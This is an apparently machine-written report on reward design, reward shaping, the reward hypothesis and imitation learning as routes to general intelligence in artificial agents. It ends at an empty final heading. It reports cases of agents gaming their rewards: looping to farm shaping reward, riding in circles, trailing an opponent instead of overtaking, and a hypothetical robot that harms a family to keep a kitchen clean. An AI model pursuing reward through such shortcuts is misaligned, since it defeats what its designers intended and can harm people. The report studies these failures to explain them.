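# Designed reward signals and imitation learning as routes to general intelligence in artificial agents

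## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning and imitation learning are two ways for a machine to learn how to act. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things out and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. In imitation learning, the program learns from records of someone else, usually a person, doing the task. Engineers have used both methods to train machines for particular jobs, such as playing one game or controlling one robot arm. Researchers dispute whether either method, or a combination of the two, could produce a machine that is competent at nearly everything. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward could suffice by itself. Other researchers rely more on human examples or on predicting human text.

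### The agent and its reward

An agent is a system that observes and acts, and everything it interacts with is its environment. One example from Silver and colleagues is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. At each time step the robot receives an observation (a camera image, say, and the positions of its joints) and takes an action. One step later it receives a new observation and a reward, which is always a single number. The robot's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. A policy may involve chance, giving each possible action a probability.

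The agent in this technical sense is smaller than the robot. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the convention that anything the agent cannot change at will is part of the environment, including the motors, the arm and the cameras. The calculation of the reward is also part of the environment, even if the agent knows exactly how it works, because the reward defines the task and the agent should not be able to redefine its task at will.

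What the agent has to make large is the whole stream of reward still to come. For a game that ends, a plain sum will do. A kitchen robot may run for years, and then the sum can grow without limit, so the usual objective is the discounted return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further in the future they are. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of the discounted rewards is finite.

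Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 at every step on which the worktop is clean and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If the worktop stays clean from now on, the return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the worktop is dirty and the robot spends two steps wiping it without reward, then keeps it clean for good, the return is 8.1. If the robot goes ten steps without reward before the worktop is clean, the return is about 3.5. Without discounting, all three returns would be infinite and could not be used to compare the robots' behavior. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, and since the first step of wiping brings no reward, the robot would have no reason to begin.

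The same figures illustrate the value function, which is the agent's learned estimate of the total reward still to come from a given situation. A dirty worktop has a value of 8.1 under the brisk policy and 3.5 under the slow one. The value at each step depends on the value at the next. Halfway through the brisk wipe, the value is 9, so the value one step earlier is the reward on that step plus γ times 9, which is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Many learning methods use this relation because it lets an agent improve its estimate for the current step from its estimate for the next one, without waiting for the task to end.

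Reward maximisation means training an agent by trial and error to make its expected return as large as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the process with a thermostat that receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is close to random, so it switches the heater on and off whatever the temperature, and the room's temperature swings widely. Over many episodes, the policy shifts towards heating when the room is cold because that brings more reward, so nobody has to program that rule.

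### Designed rewards and learned rewards

A reward is designed when its number comes from a rule that the agent's makers wrote. The thermostat's two-degree band is such a rule. So is the usual reward for chess, which is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. The rule is often only a few lines of code, but it strongly affects what the agent learns. The essay *we need a field of reward function design* gives the example of an agent that learns a board game from +1 for winning and −1 for losing. With the two signs swapped, the same training produces an expert at losing.

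For most practical tasks the rule takes more work than that. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, break the work into steps and use a car journey as one illustration. The designer lists what the journey should achieve, then asks why each item matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". Each underlying aim then needs a measurable stand-in. Time is easy to measure as the length of the trip in seconds, but the stand-in for the risk of collisions might be the car's peak acceleration, which is a different thing. Finally, the designer weights the measurements and adds them together. According to Shi and Knox, even experienced practitioners commonly design rewards by trial and error.

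For language models, the typical designed reward is a verifiable reward, meaning one computed by an automatic check. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the common form as the sum of two checks, one for whether the final answer matches the known correct answer and one for whether the response has the required format. Such checks are hard to write when many different responses would be correct, as with a mathematical proof.

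The alternative is to learn the reward from human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the problem of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Any reward for it must be some function of its sensor readings, and it is far from clear which function. People can nonetheless recognise a well-cleaned table. In their method a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every moment of each clip, and training adjusts the network until its rewards predict the choices people make, according to the formula

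P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

in which r(A) is the sum of the estimated rewards over clip A. If the two sums are equal, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is one half; if A is ahead by one unit it is about 73%. The agent then trains on the network's output as if it were an ordinary reward.

The kitchen robot's reward can be designed or learned. If a program computes it by counting dirty dishes in the camera image, the reward is designed. Silver and colleagues suggest in a footnote that cleanliness might be "judged by occasional human inspection", in which case a person supplies the reward directly. If engineers train a network on a few thousand of those inspections and then use its output as the reward, the reward is learned. Some methods combine the two. In Shi and Knox's method, the designers choose what to measure, and human preferences between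 possible outcomes determine the weights. The distinction matters because an error in a designed reward is in a rule that anyone can read, whereas a learned reward has no such rule, and its errors come from the human judgements or the network's fit to them.

In both cases the reward is distinct from what the designers would count as success. Singh, Lewis and colleagues formalise this distinction in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They use one function, analogous to biological fitness, to score an agent's whole history across a range of environments, and a separate reward function for the agent to learn from. They then search for the reward function that produces the agent with the best fitness score. Similarly, the designers of a kitchen robot want a hygienic kitchen and a contented household, and the reward they give it is a means to that.

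### Demonstrations and pretraining

A demonstration is a record of another agent, usually a human, doing a task. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), it is the sequence of observations and actions from a person's play. For the kitchen robot, it might be a recording of a person steering the arm by remote control for an hour. Imitation learning is any method by which an agent learns behaviour from demonstrations. The most direct version, behavioural cloning, trains the agent to output the action the demonstrator took and needs no reward.

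Pretraining means training a model to predict a very large body of recorded data, mostly human text, before any training on specific tasks. The result is called a base model. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" adds the name George W. Bush and then continues into fragments of calendar entries and web metadata, because such phrases occur in that sort of text. Like behavioural cloning, pretraining trains a system to reproduce what people did. But a demonstration records someone doing the task the system is meant to learn, whereas the text used in pretraining was mostly written for other purposes and covers all kinds of subjects.

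Rewards and demonstrations carry different information. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* recommends rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for captures may learn to take pieces and lose the game. On this view, the reward should convey what the designers want, and knowledge of how to achieve it belongs elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy. A demonstration mostly provides that knowledge of how, which is the basic reason for thinking that rewards and demonstrations might work well together.

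### What counts as general intelligence

In this report, general intelligence means the ability to achieve many different goals in many different situations, including new ones. This is close to a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they compared dozens of definitions and found recurring features: intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and environments change. They conclude that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, adds in a definition reproduced in *The Start Button Problem* (2025) that a generally intelligent system should cope with problems quite different from those its creators anticipated.

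Skill at a single task is no evidence of this ability. The thermostat achieves its goal almost perfectly but can do nothing else. The same holds for harder tasks, because training on one fixed problem can produce a policy that works only on that problem. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Legg and Hutter, excludes "one fixed and known environment" from the concept and requires a range of possibilities that no one can fully foresee. Driving illustrates the standard. The human brain took its present form long before there were cars, yet a person with minimal instruction learns to drive in about 30 hours of practice, by the estimate in *we need a field of reward function design*.

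A claim that an agent is general is incomplete unless it specifies the range of goals and situations, because how wide that range must be is a choice, and it affects whether a given system counts as general. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) formally defines an agent's general intelligence as its expected performance on goals and environments drawn from two stated probability distributions, so an agent may score well under one pair of distributions and badly under another. A variant of this definition divides performance by the computing effort spent on each goal.

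A single environment can contain many tasks. Silver and colleagues observe that an animal lives in one world but may have to forage, fight and flee in it. They argue that one reward in a sufficiently rich environment could demand an equally wide range of abilities from an artificial agent. A robot that works only in a clean test kitchen could have the same reward as one that works in homes across a city, yet face very different demands.

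### Four routes and three questions

Reward and copying give four routes to a broadly capable agent. With reward alone, the agent starts from a more or less random policy and learns only from the numerical reward it receives, so the kitchen robot would begin by waving its arm about. With copying alone, engineers would record people cleaning kitchens and train the robot to copy them. The other two routes combine reward and copying. In the third, the robot might first learn from the recordings and then improve by trial and error. In the fourth, it could be rewarded in a way that makes copying people worthwhile.

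Language models have taken the remaining route, pretraining followed by reward. Lambert contrasts it with traditional reinforcement learning, in which the agent starts from a random policy; here training on rewards begins with a base model that already has many abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares intelligence to a cake, in which learning from unlabelled data is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. Actual systems don't fit neatly under the four headings, because developers of language models usually insert a stage of copying selected examples between pretraining and reward, and they often use designed and learned rewards together.

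The question of whether any of these routes leads to general intelligence is too large to test directly, but it divides into three smaller questions that evidence can help answer.

Can a reward express what its designers want? The textbook tradition rests on the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Even if that is true, designers still have to find a reward that captures their goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an exercise about a robot in a maze that earns 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. Its designer sees no improvement, because escaping after ten steps and escaping after ten thousand both return 1, so nothing in the reward favours speed. A reward of −1 for every step would have done so. *Inverse Reward Design* treats any reward a person writes as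 evidence about what that person wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations they had in mind when writing it.

A reward can express the goal correctly without helping the agent find behaviour that earns it. The chess reward, for example, expresses its goal perfectly but gives no information about how to win. Rewards of this type are called sparse because they are non-zero only on rare events. A robot that receives a reward of 1 only when the entire kitchen is spotless could move at random for a very long time without earning it. Designers can add intermediate rewards, and *RDA* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, compares sparse rewards with hand-made dense ones that also reward things like getting closer to the target. But each added term is another statement of what the designers want, and it can be wrong.

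What an agent learns may not carry over to new tasks. A robot trained in one kitchen may fail in another because it lacks the skills it needs there, for example if it has never used a gas hob. It may also fail because the reward no longer fits. A dish counter that worked in the first kitchen could count a patterned tablecloth as a stack of dirty plates, and a robot still learning from that reward would then use its skills to remove the tablecloth. Only the first failure is a lack of ability, and a test that records only success or failure will not distinguish between them.

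The three questions do not matter equally for every route. Copying alone avoids the first two in their usual form, since nobody has to write a reward and the agent does not have to discover anything by chance. But the demonstrations must show what the designers want, and somebody must be able to give them. Christiano and colleagues point out that this is difficult for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

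## What a reward signal can specify and how its design affects learning

Designers write the reward, and a learning rule changes the agent by turning each reward into a small correction. In many agents, the correction comes from a prediction error. The agent predicts how much reward is still to come, takes one step, and compares the prediction with the result of that step.

### From reward to behaviour

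The standard form of this comparison is the temporal-difference error. In the notation of *Chapter 6 Temporal Difference Learning*, it is

δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

Sₜ is the state at time t, meaning the situation as the agent represents it, and V(Sₜ) is the agent's estimate of the total reward to come from there. One step later the agent has received the reward Rₜ₊₁ and is in a new state, Sₜ₊₁, whose estimated value it discounts by γ. The first two terms together make a second estimate of the same total, usually a better one, because one step of it is actual reward. If δₜ is positive, the step went better than predicted and the agent raises V(Sₜ). If δₜ is negative, it lowers V(Sₜ). It moves only part of the way each time:

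V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

where α, the step size, is a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, has already learned that a clean worktop is worth 10 but still gives a dirty or half-wiped worktop a value of 0. On its first wipe, the step from dirty to half-wiped produces no error, since both values are 0. The step from half-wiped to clean produces an error of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the value of a half-wiped worktop rises to 4.5. On the second wipe, the first step also produces an error, 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, and the value of a dirty worktop rises to about 2. After enough wipes, the values settle at 9 for a half-wiped worktop and 8.1 for a dirty one. Knowledge of the reward spreads backwards from the event that earns it, one step per attempt in this simple version. If a cat then makes a half-wiped worktop dirty again, the error is negative, 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71.

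Better predictions matter only if they change what the agent does. One method is to learn a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. In Q-learning, the method that Singh and colleagues use in their experiments, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions b available there. This is the same kind of correction as before. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest Q, and now and then it takes a random one in case its estimates are wrong. Another common design, the actor-critic, keeps the policy in a component of its own. A positive error after an action then makes the agent more likely to take that action again in the same state.

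The mechanism explains why sparse rewards are so hard to learn from. If all the values start at zero and the robot receives no reward until the whole kitchen is spotless, every error is zero and the policy does not improve until the first success. A reward therefore both defines the task and supplies the errors from which the agent learns.

### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximising a summed reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, combine it with John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI.

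Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the hypothesis with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind for Bob, an agent that maximises whatever reward she gives him. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

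One example is a robot on a grid of squares whose task is to keep moving in any one direction. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. For all four to be best from every square, the reward would have to make all four moves equally good in every square. But then a zigzag would earn as much as a straight line, even though the task rules out zigzags.

In a smaller example of theirs, the task is to take a different action in each of two states. Suppose the kitchen robot must mop one room and vacuum another, and either room can be the one it mops. Let a and b be the rewards for mopping and vacuuming the first room, and c and d the rewards for mopping and vacuuming the second. The acceptable totals are a + d and b + c. The unacceptable ones, for using the same tool twice, are a + c and b + d. Each pair adds up to a + b + c + d, so the acceptable totals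 cannot both be higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice picks.

Both examples fail because the right action depends on something the state leaves out. If the robot's state includes the direction of its last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that direction works. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel and others that fixes the two-state case by enlarging the state in the same way. But Abel and colleagues note that rewards based on the whole history are hard to learn from, because the number of possible histories grows quickly with their length.

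Such tasks also appear when tasks are generated at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm checks a task quickly by turning it into a set of linear inequalities, and it either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but Alice has to know the environment completely to run it.

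Another of their theorems is more directly relevant to general intelligence. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who does not know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write one reward in advance that works in every possible environment.

### The conditions under which the hypothesis is true

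Bowling and colleagues started from the designer's preferences instead. They asked what conditions preferences over possible histories, and over gambles between histories, must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. They answered with five axioms, the first four of which come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Completeness means that, given any two options, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

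Preferences that satisfy these four can be summarised by a utility, a score for each complete history. That is not yet a reward that arrives step by step, because the score might depend on the entire past. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. Put the same step t at the front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them changes by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on that step alone. The utility u of a history h with t in front of it then splits into two parts:

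u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is a discounted return whose discount may vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues proved that a reward and discount of this kind exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The axioms show exactly where an objection to the hypothesis applies. For example, a constraint can lead to preferences that violate independence. Suppose the household wants the kitchen as clean as possible, provided that the robot breaks no more than one plate a day on average. Plan A scores 10 for cleanliness and breaks one plate a day. Plan B scores 12 and breaks two, so the household prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day between the chosen plan and doing nothing, which scores 0 and breaks nothing. Plan A then averages a score of 5 and half a broken plate a day, while plan B averages 6 and one plate. Both are within the limit, so the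 household now prefers B. Mixing both plans with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates independence, so no reward can represent the household's preferences.

Aversion to risk can violate the fifth axiom. In a case that Bowling and colleagues describe, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to add either 0 or 1. If its designer dislikes variation strongly enough, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A policy with no memory of the first number cannot do this. Adding that number to the state removes the violation.

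Enlarging the state does not help a designer whose preferences are incomplete. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that writing down a Markov reward means treating every pair of outcomes as comparable. Someone who cannot compare justice and mercy is not indifferent between them, but a single number cannot represent that difference. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out the conditions under which a Markov reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those sensitive to risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

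The reward hypothesis therefore holds for only some goals. An engineer can usually fix the problem when it is a missing piece of memory. Incomparable values and constraints on averages are more serious problems, though a designer may decide that a reward close to the real goal is good enough. The formal results do not establish how often such a reward would be good enough.

### One number or several

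Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, object to representing reward as a single number. An animal has to eat, drink, avoid pain and reproduce, and these aims conflict. Vamplew and colleagues propose giving an agent a vector of rewards, one for each objective. They are responding to a paper by Silver and colleagues, who had already addressed this objection by arguing that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

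A single reward signal can combine several goals as a weighted sum, but some compromises won't maximize that sum under any choice of weights. Suppose a household wants its robot to keep the house clean and stay quiet, and the robot has three possible policies. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on each. With weights of 0.5 each, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. If the weights are unequal but still sum to 1, either the first or the second policy totals more than 5, while the third still totals 4. The third policy therefore never has the highest total, although a household that judges the robot by the lower of its two scores would prefer it.

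A single reward can still represent the lower of two scores if the designer gives that score to the agent at the end of each day. The agent would then need to keep a running record of both scores, and its reward would be sparse instead of steady. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that vector Markov rewards can express more than scalar ones, but add that this always requires giving up at least one of the axioms. Whether that is a fault depends on how important one considers the axioms.

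Vamplew and colleagues also argue, more practically, that a single weighting of objectives is fixed when the designer writes it down. If the household has a baby and quiet becomes more important, an agent trained on the old weighting has learned only one balance, whereas an agent that kept the scores separate could have learned a range of policies in advance and switched between them. Silver and colleagues suppose that an agent maximising one reward in a rich environment could develop this flexibility on its own. Vamplew and colleagues accept that it might, but think it easier to build in separate objectives from the start. They also expect designers to make fewer mistakes when they can state each objective directly. Their paper reports no experiment testing either expectation. It makes a strong case against the weighted sum, but its claim about what general intelligence requires is much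 less secure.

### Shaping: extra rewards that leave the task alone

Adding intermediate rewards to a sparse one is called reward shaping, and the obvious way to do it can go badly wrong.

A hypothetical robot starts five steps from a goal. It receives a reward of 10 for arriving, which ends the episode, and there is no discounting. To help it along, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight there now earns 5 + 10 = 15. But the robot can also step forward and back repeatedly, earning 1 for each pair of steps. After 32 steps it has 16, more than it would have got by walking straight to the goal. It can continue indefinitely, so it maximises the shaped reward by never reaching the goal.

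In a 1998 report quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step from s to the next state s′ the reward

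F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Under their theorem, every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round.

In the example, suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal, so that it rises from −5 at the start to 0 at the goal. With γ = 1, a step forward earns +1 and a step back earns −1. A step forward and a step back now add up to 0, as does any other loop, because the robot ends at the potential it started from. Every route from the start to the goal earns exactly 5 in shaping rewards, whatever its length. Because this total is the same for every route, it cannot change which route is best.

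With discounting, the terms cancel in the same way. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, … sₙ, the shaping rewards add up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded, the first part shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. In Klassen's version of the proof, shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same.

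The theorem's converse is that, if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, potential differences are the only additions that are always safe, apart from rescaling the reward. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Abel and Herrmann (2025), gives a chess example of a tempting but unsafe addition, in which the player receives 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen, on top of 1 for winning. A potential based on the pieces on the board would give credit for capturing a piece and take it back for losing one. If the potential is zero once the game is over, the final move also cancels any remaining credit, so a player who makes many captures but loses the game gains nothing from them.

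The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. As Klassen notes, the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero in every state, which makes it easy to learn. A designer who already knew that function would have little need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess at it. Ng and colleagues made such a guess for a robot crossing a square grid, where each move succeeded with probability 0.8. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8, which gives about the number of steps the robot should need, and used the negative of that number as the potential. For a harder grid, where the robot had to collect flags in a fixed order, they based the guess on how many flags it already had.

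A potential is therefore a way to give the agent prior knowledge. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, an agent that receives the shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials in its table of values. The agent learns faster if the potentials are a good guess and slower if they lead it to explore in the wrong places, but the best policy is the same either way.

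### When the best reward is not the goal itself

The shaping theorem protects the optimal policy, but an agent with a short life and a simple learning rule may never get near the optimal policy. For such an agent, the designer might do better with a reward that differs from the real goal. In symbols, the reward that Singh and colleagues search for is

r* = arg max E[F(h)]

where F(h) is the fitness score of the agent's history h. The search covers all the rewards the agent could use, and the average is over the environments it might live in and the histories that result. The most direct translation of the goal into a reward is one of the candidates, so the best reward can never do worse than the direct one. How much better it can do is a matter for experiment.

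One experiment used a 6-by-6 grid, divided by barriers into four areas, with boxes in two of its corners. The boxes stayed in the same corners throughout an agent's life and moved between lives. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped one step after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat at once. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so it could not gain any fitness in the first half of its life.

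Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of two boxes. The best direct translation of the goal gave 0.5 for having just eaten and −0.01 for being hungry. The best reward function overall gave 0.5 for having eaten if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. It gave −0.05 for most hungry states, but only −0.01 if a box was half open. That small difference made opening boxes attractive even when they were empty. The agent spent the half of its life without food learning to reach and open the boxes, so it already knew how to do both when the food appeared.

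On average over 200 sampled environments, agents with this reward ate more than agents with the best direct translation. They ran back and forth between the two boxes, which worked because the walk usually took less than the ten steps an open box needed to close. Agents with the direct reward mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some of the other rewards kept both boxes open even longer but didn't stop to eat. The experiment shows that the best reward can differ from the goal. Because the environment was tiny and the search close to exhaustive, it doesn't show that anyone could find such a reward for a harder problem.

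### Curiosity

A reward for opening empty boxes resembles what psychologists call intrinsic motivation, which makes an animal do something for its own sake. Singh and colleagues describe experiments in which hungry rats explored new places instead of eating and crossed electrified grids to reach them, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. They argue that such drives evolved because exploring tended to bring benefits later.

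Engineers have copied the idea with curiosity rewards, which the agent receives for encountering something new. In a common form, the agent learns to predict its next observation and receives a reward equal to its prediction error. (This differs from the temporal-difference error, which is about reward.) A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would get some reward for opening a drawer for the first time and almost none for opening it for the hundredth. Unlike hand-made shaping rewards, curiosity rewards can be designed without knowledge of the particular task, and they give the agent something to learn from long before its first success.

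The usual counterexample to rewarding prediction error is a television showing random static. The next frame is unpredictable, so the error never falls, and an agent can collect high reward by watching the screen. Rewarding improvement in prediction avoids this, since predictions of static do not improve, but improvement is harder to measure. A curiosity reward can also lead an agent to learn things that are novel but not useful, such as how plates break. Finally, such a reward is not in general a difference of potentials, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that adding it preserves the best policy.

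### How designers arrive at a reward

People wrote the rewards for the best-known agents of the late 2010s and early 2020s by hand, and *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) collects what the agents' makers reported. The board game Go used the same reward as is usual for chess. The programmers still had to choose a scoring rule that a computer could apply, because human players do not fully agree on when a game has ended and how to count it.

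OpenAI Five, which OpenAI described in 2019, learned to play the team video game Dota 2 using a reward that was a weighted sum of many signals from the game. People who knew the game well chose the weights by judgement and then adjusted them a handful of times. The developers also trained a version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. That version learned about ten times more slowly, and for a while in the middle of training it hardly improved. This suggests that, in this case, the extra signals mattered more for speed than for whether the agent could learn at all.

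The reward for Sony's racing agent, which beat champion players of the driving game Gran Turismo, took more revision. At first, it rewarded progress round the track and penalized leaving the track or hitting a wall. When only progress earned reward, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without the risk of a collision. The designers had wanted the agent to win races from the outset, but they realized that their reward did not specify this only after watching a trained agent. They then added a reward for overtaking.

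Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that designers who choose a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the learning algorithm they are using. A different algorithm may then learn badly from the same reward. We would expect this from the framework of Singh and colleagues, in which the best reward depends on the agent as well as the goal.

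Mathewson's main worry is that designing rewards by hand will be hard to scale. A game's code can compute a reward, but the world outside games has no such code, and an agent meant to do many different things would need someone to write and test a new reward rule for each. Demonstrations can reduce some of this work by bringing the agent close enough to success to learn from a sparse reward. A machine could also write the rewards.

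In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and it wrote a batch of candidate rewards as short programs. The system trained an agent on each reward, returned the training statistics to GPT-4, and prompted it for an improved batch. On most of the simulated robot tasks, the resulting rewards worked better than those written by human experts. *RDA* (2026) belongs to the same line of research.

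Eureka does the kind of search that Singh and colleagues described, but its candidate rewards come from a language model rather than a nearly exhaustive list. It works best when training runs take little compute, since every candidate requires one. A person also has to supply a separate measure of success for choosing the best candidate. This is easy enough for a simulated hand spinning a pen, but for a household that wants a clean, quiet kitchen with its plates intact, writing the measure raises the same difficulties as writing the reward.

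## Whether maximising reward alone is enough

A designer would never finish building a generally intelligent agent if every task needed a separate reward. Silver and colleagues argue that a single simple reward might be enough, even one not directly related to most of the abilities the agent would need.

### From one reward to many abilities

Silver and colleagues give the example of a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. A designer could produce any of these abilities in a machine by rewarding that ability directly, for instance by giving an agent reward each time it identified an object correctly. Silver and colleagues make the stronger claim that the abilities will appear as by-products of pursuing some other goal.

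Silver and colleagues start from the premise that rich environments, above all the natural world, are so complicated that an agent needs many abilities to do well in them. Any agent that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore have those abilities. Their second premise is that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward will eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. If both premises are true, a good enough trial-and-error learner in a rich enough environment would become generally intelligent.

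A person born in the Arctic has to cope with polar bears and ice, and a person born in Africa with lions and savannah. Silver and colleagues argue that the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds what any agent could hold, so it cannot all be built in beforehand and each agent has to learn the part its own life requires. They argue that an agent also has to generalise, even within a single environment. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may find a new tree every day, get injured or live through a drought, so it has to keep applying old experience to new situations.

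Silver and colleagues give the example of an agent that receives a reward of +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. At first it needs only to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it would have to find its way to pebble beaches and understand how tides move the stones. It might collect even more by persuading people to help, using vehicles, quarrying rock and shaping it into new pebbles, or building a corporation. They conclude that the route to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to the choice of reward.

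How robust the argument is depends on details that the example leaves open, such as how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent can either pick up 200 pebbles a day by hand or collect nothing for 100 days while it builds a quarry that then yields 200,000 a day. With a discount rate of 0.99 per day, picking by hand returns 200/(1 − 0.99) = 20,000 and the quarry returns about 7.3 million. With a rate of 0.9, picking by hand returns 2,000 and the quarry about 53, so the agent maximises its reward by picking up pebbles by hand forever.

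Whether an agent needs an ability also depends on whether it can earn the same reward more easily without it. Silver and colleagues list language and social intelligence among the abilities that a kitchen robot would presumably need, so that it could predict messes from conversation and encourage children to make fewer of them. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the robot could maximise cleanliness just as well by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. A less destructive robot might lock the kitchen door, and neither robot would need to talk to a child. Rich environments contain many such shortcuts as well as many difficulties. The pebble reward is more demanding than the cleanliness reward partly because there are always more pebbles to collect, whereas there is a limit to how clean a kitchen can be.

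### From maximising to learning

The argument so far concerns an agent that already maximises its reward. Whether a real agent would learn to do so is a separate question. In chess, for example, a perfect strategy exists, and a player who had it would have every chess ability, but knowing that it exists does not help anyone find the moves.

Silver and colleagues "do not offer any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of learning agents, meaning how much experience an agent would need. They accept that someone could construct environments in which learning fails, and that progress will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the assumptions built into it. They conjecture that powerful learners in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. An agent that already maximises reward must, almost by logic, have the abilities its environment requires,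 but the abilities of an agent that is still learning also depend on what it happens to discover, and in what order.

Rajagopal (2023), in *What's Next if Reward is Enough?*, lists some of the questions this leaves for anyone who wants to build such an agent: which algorithm to use, what the reward should look like and how the agent could quickly apply what it has learned to new tasks. Rajagopal looks for answers in animals, which learn from reward but also have built-in drives and learn from one another.

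### Is the argument circular?

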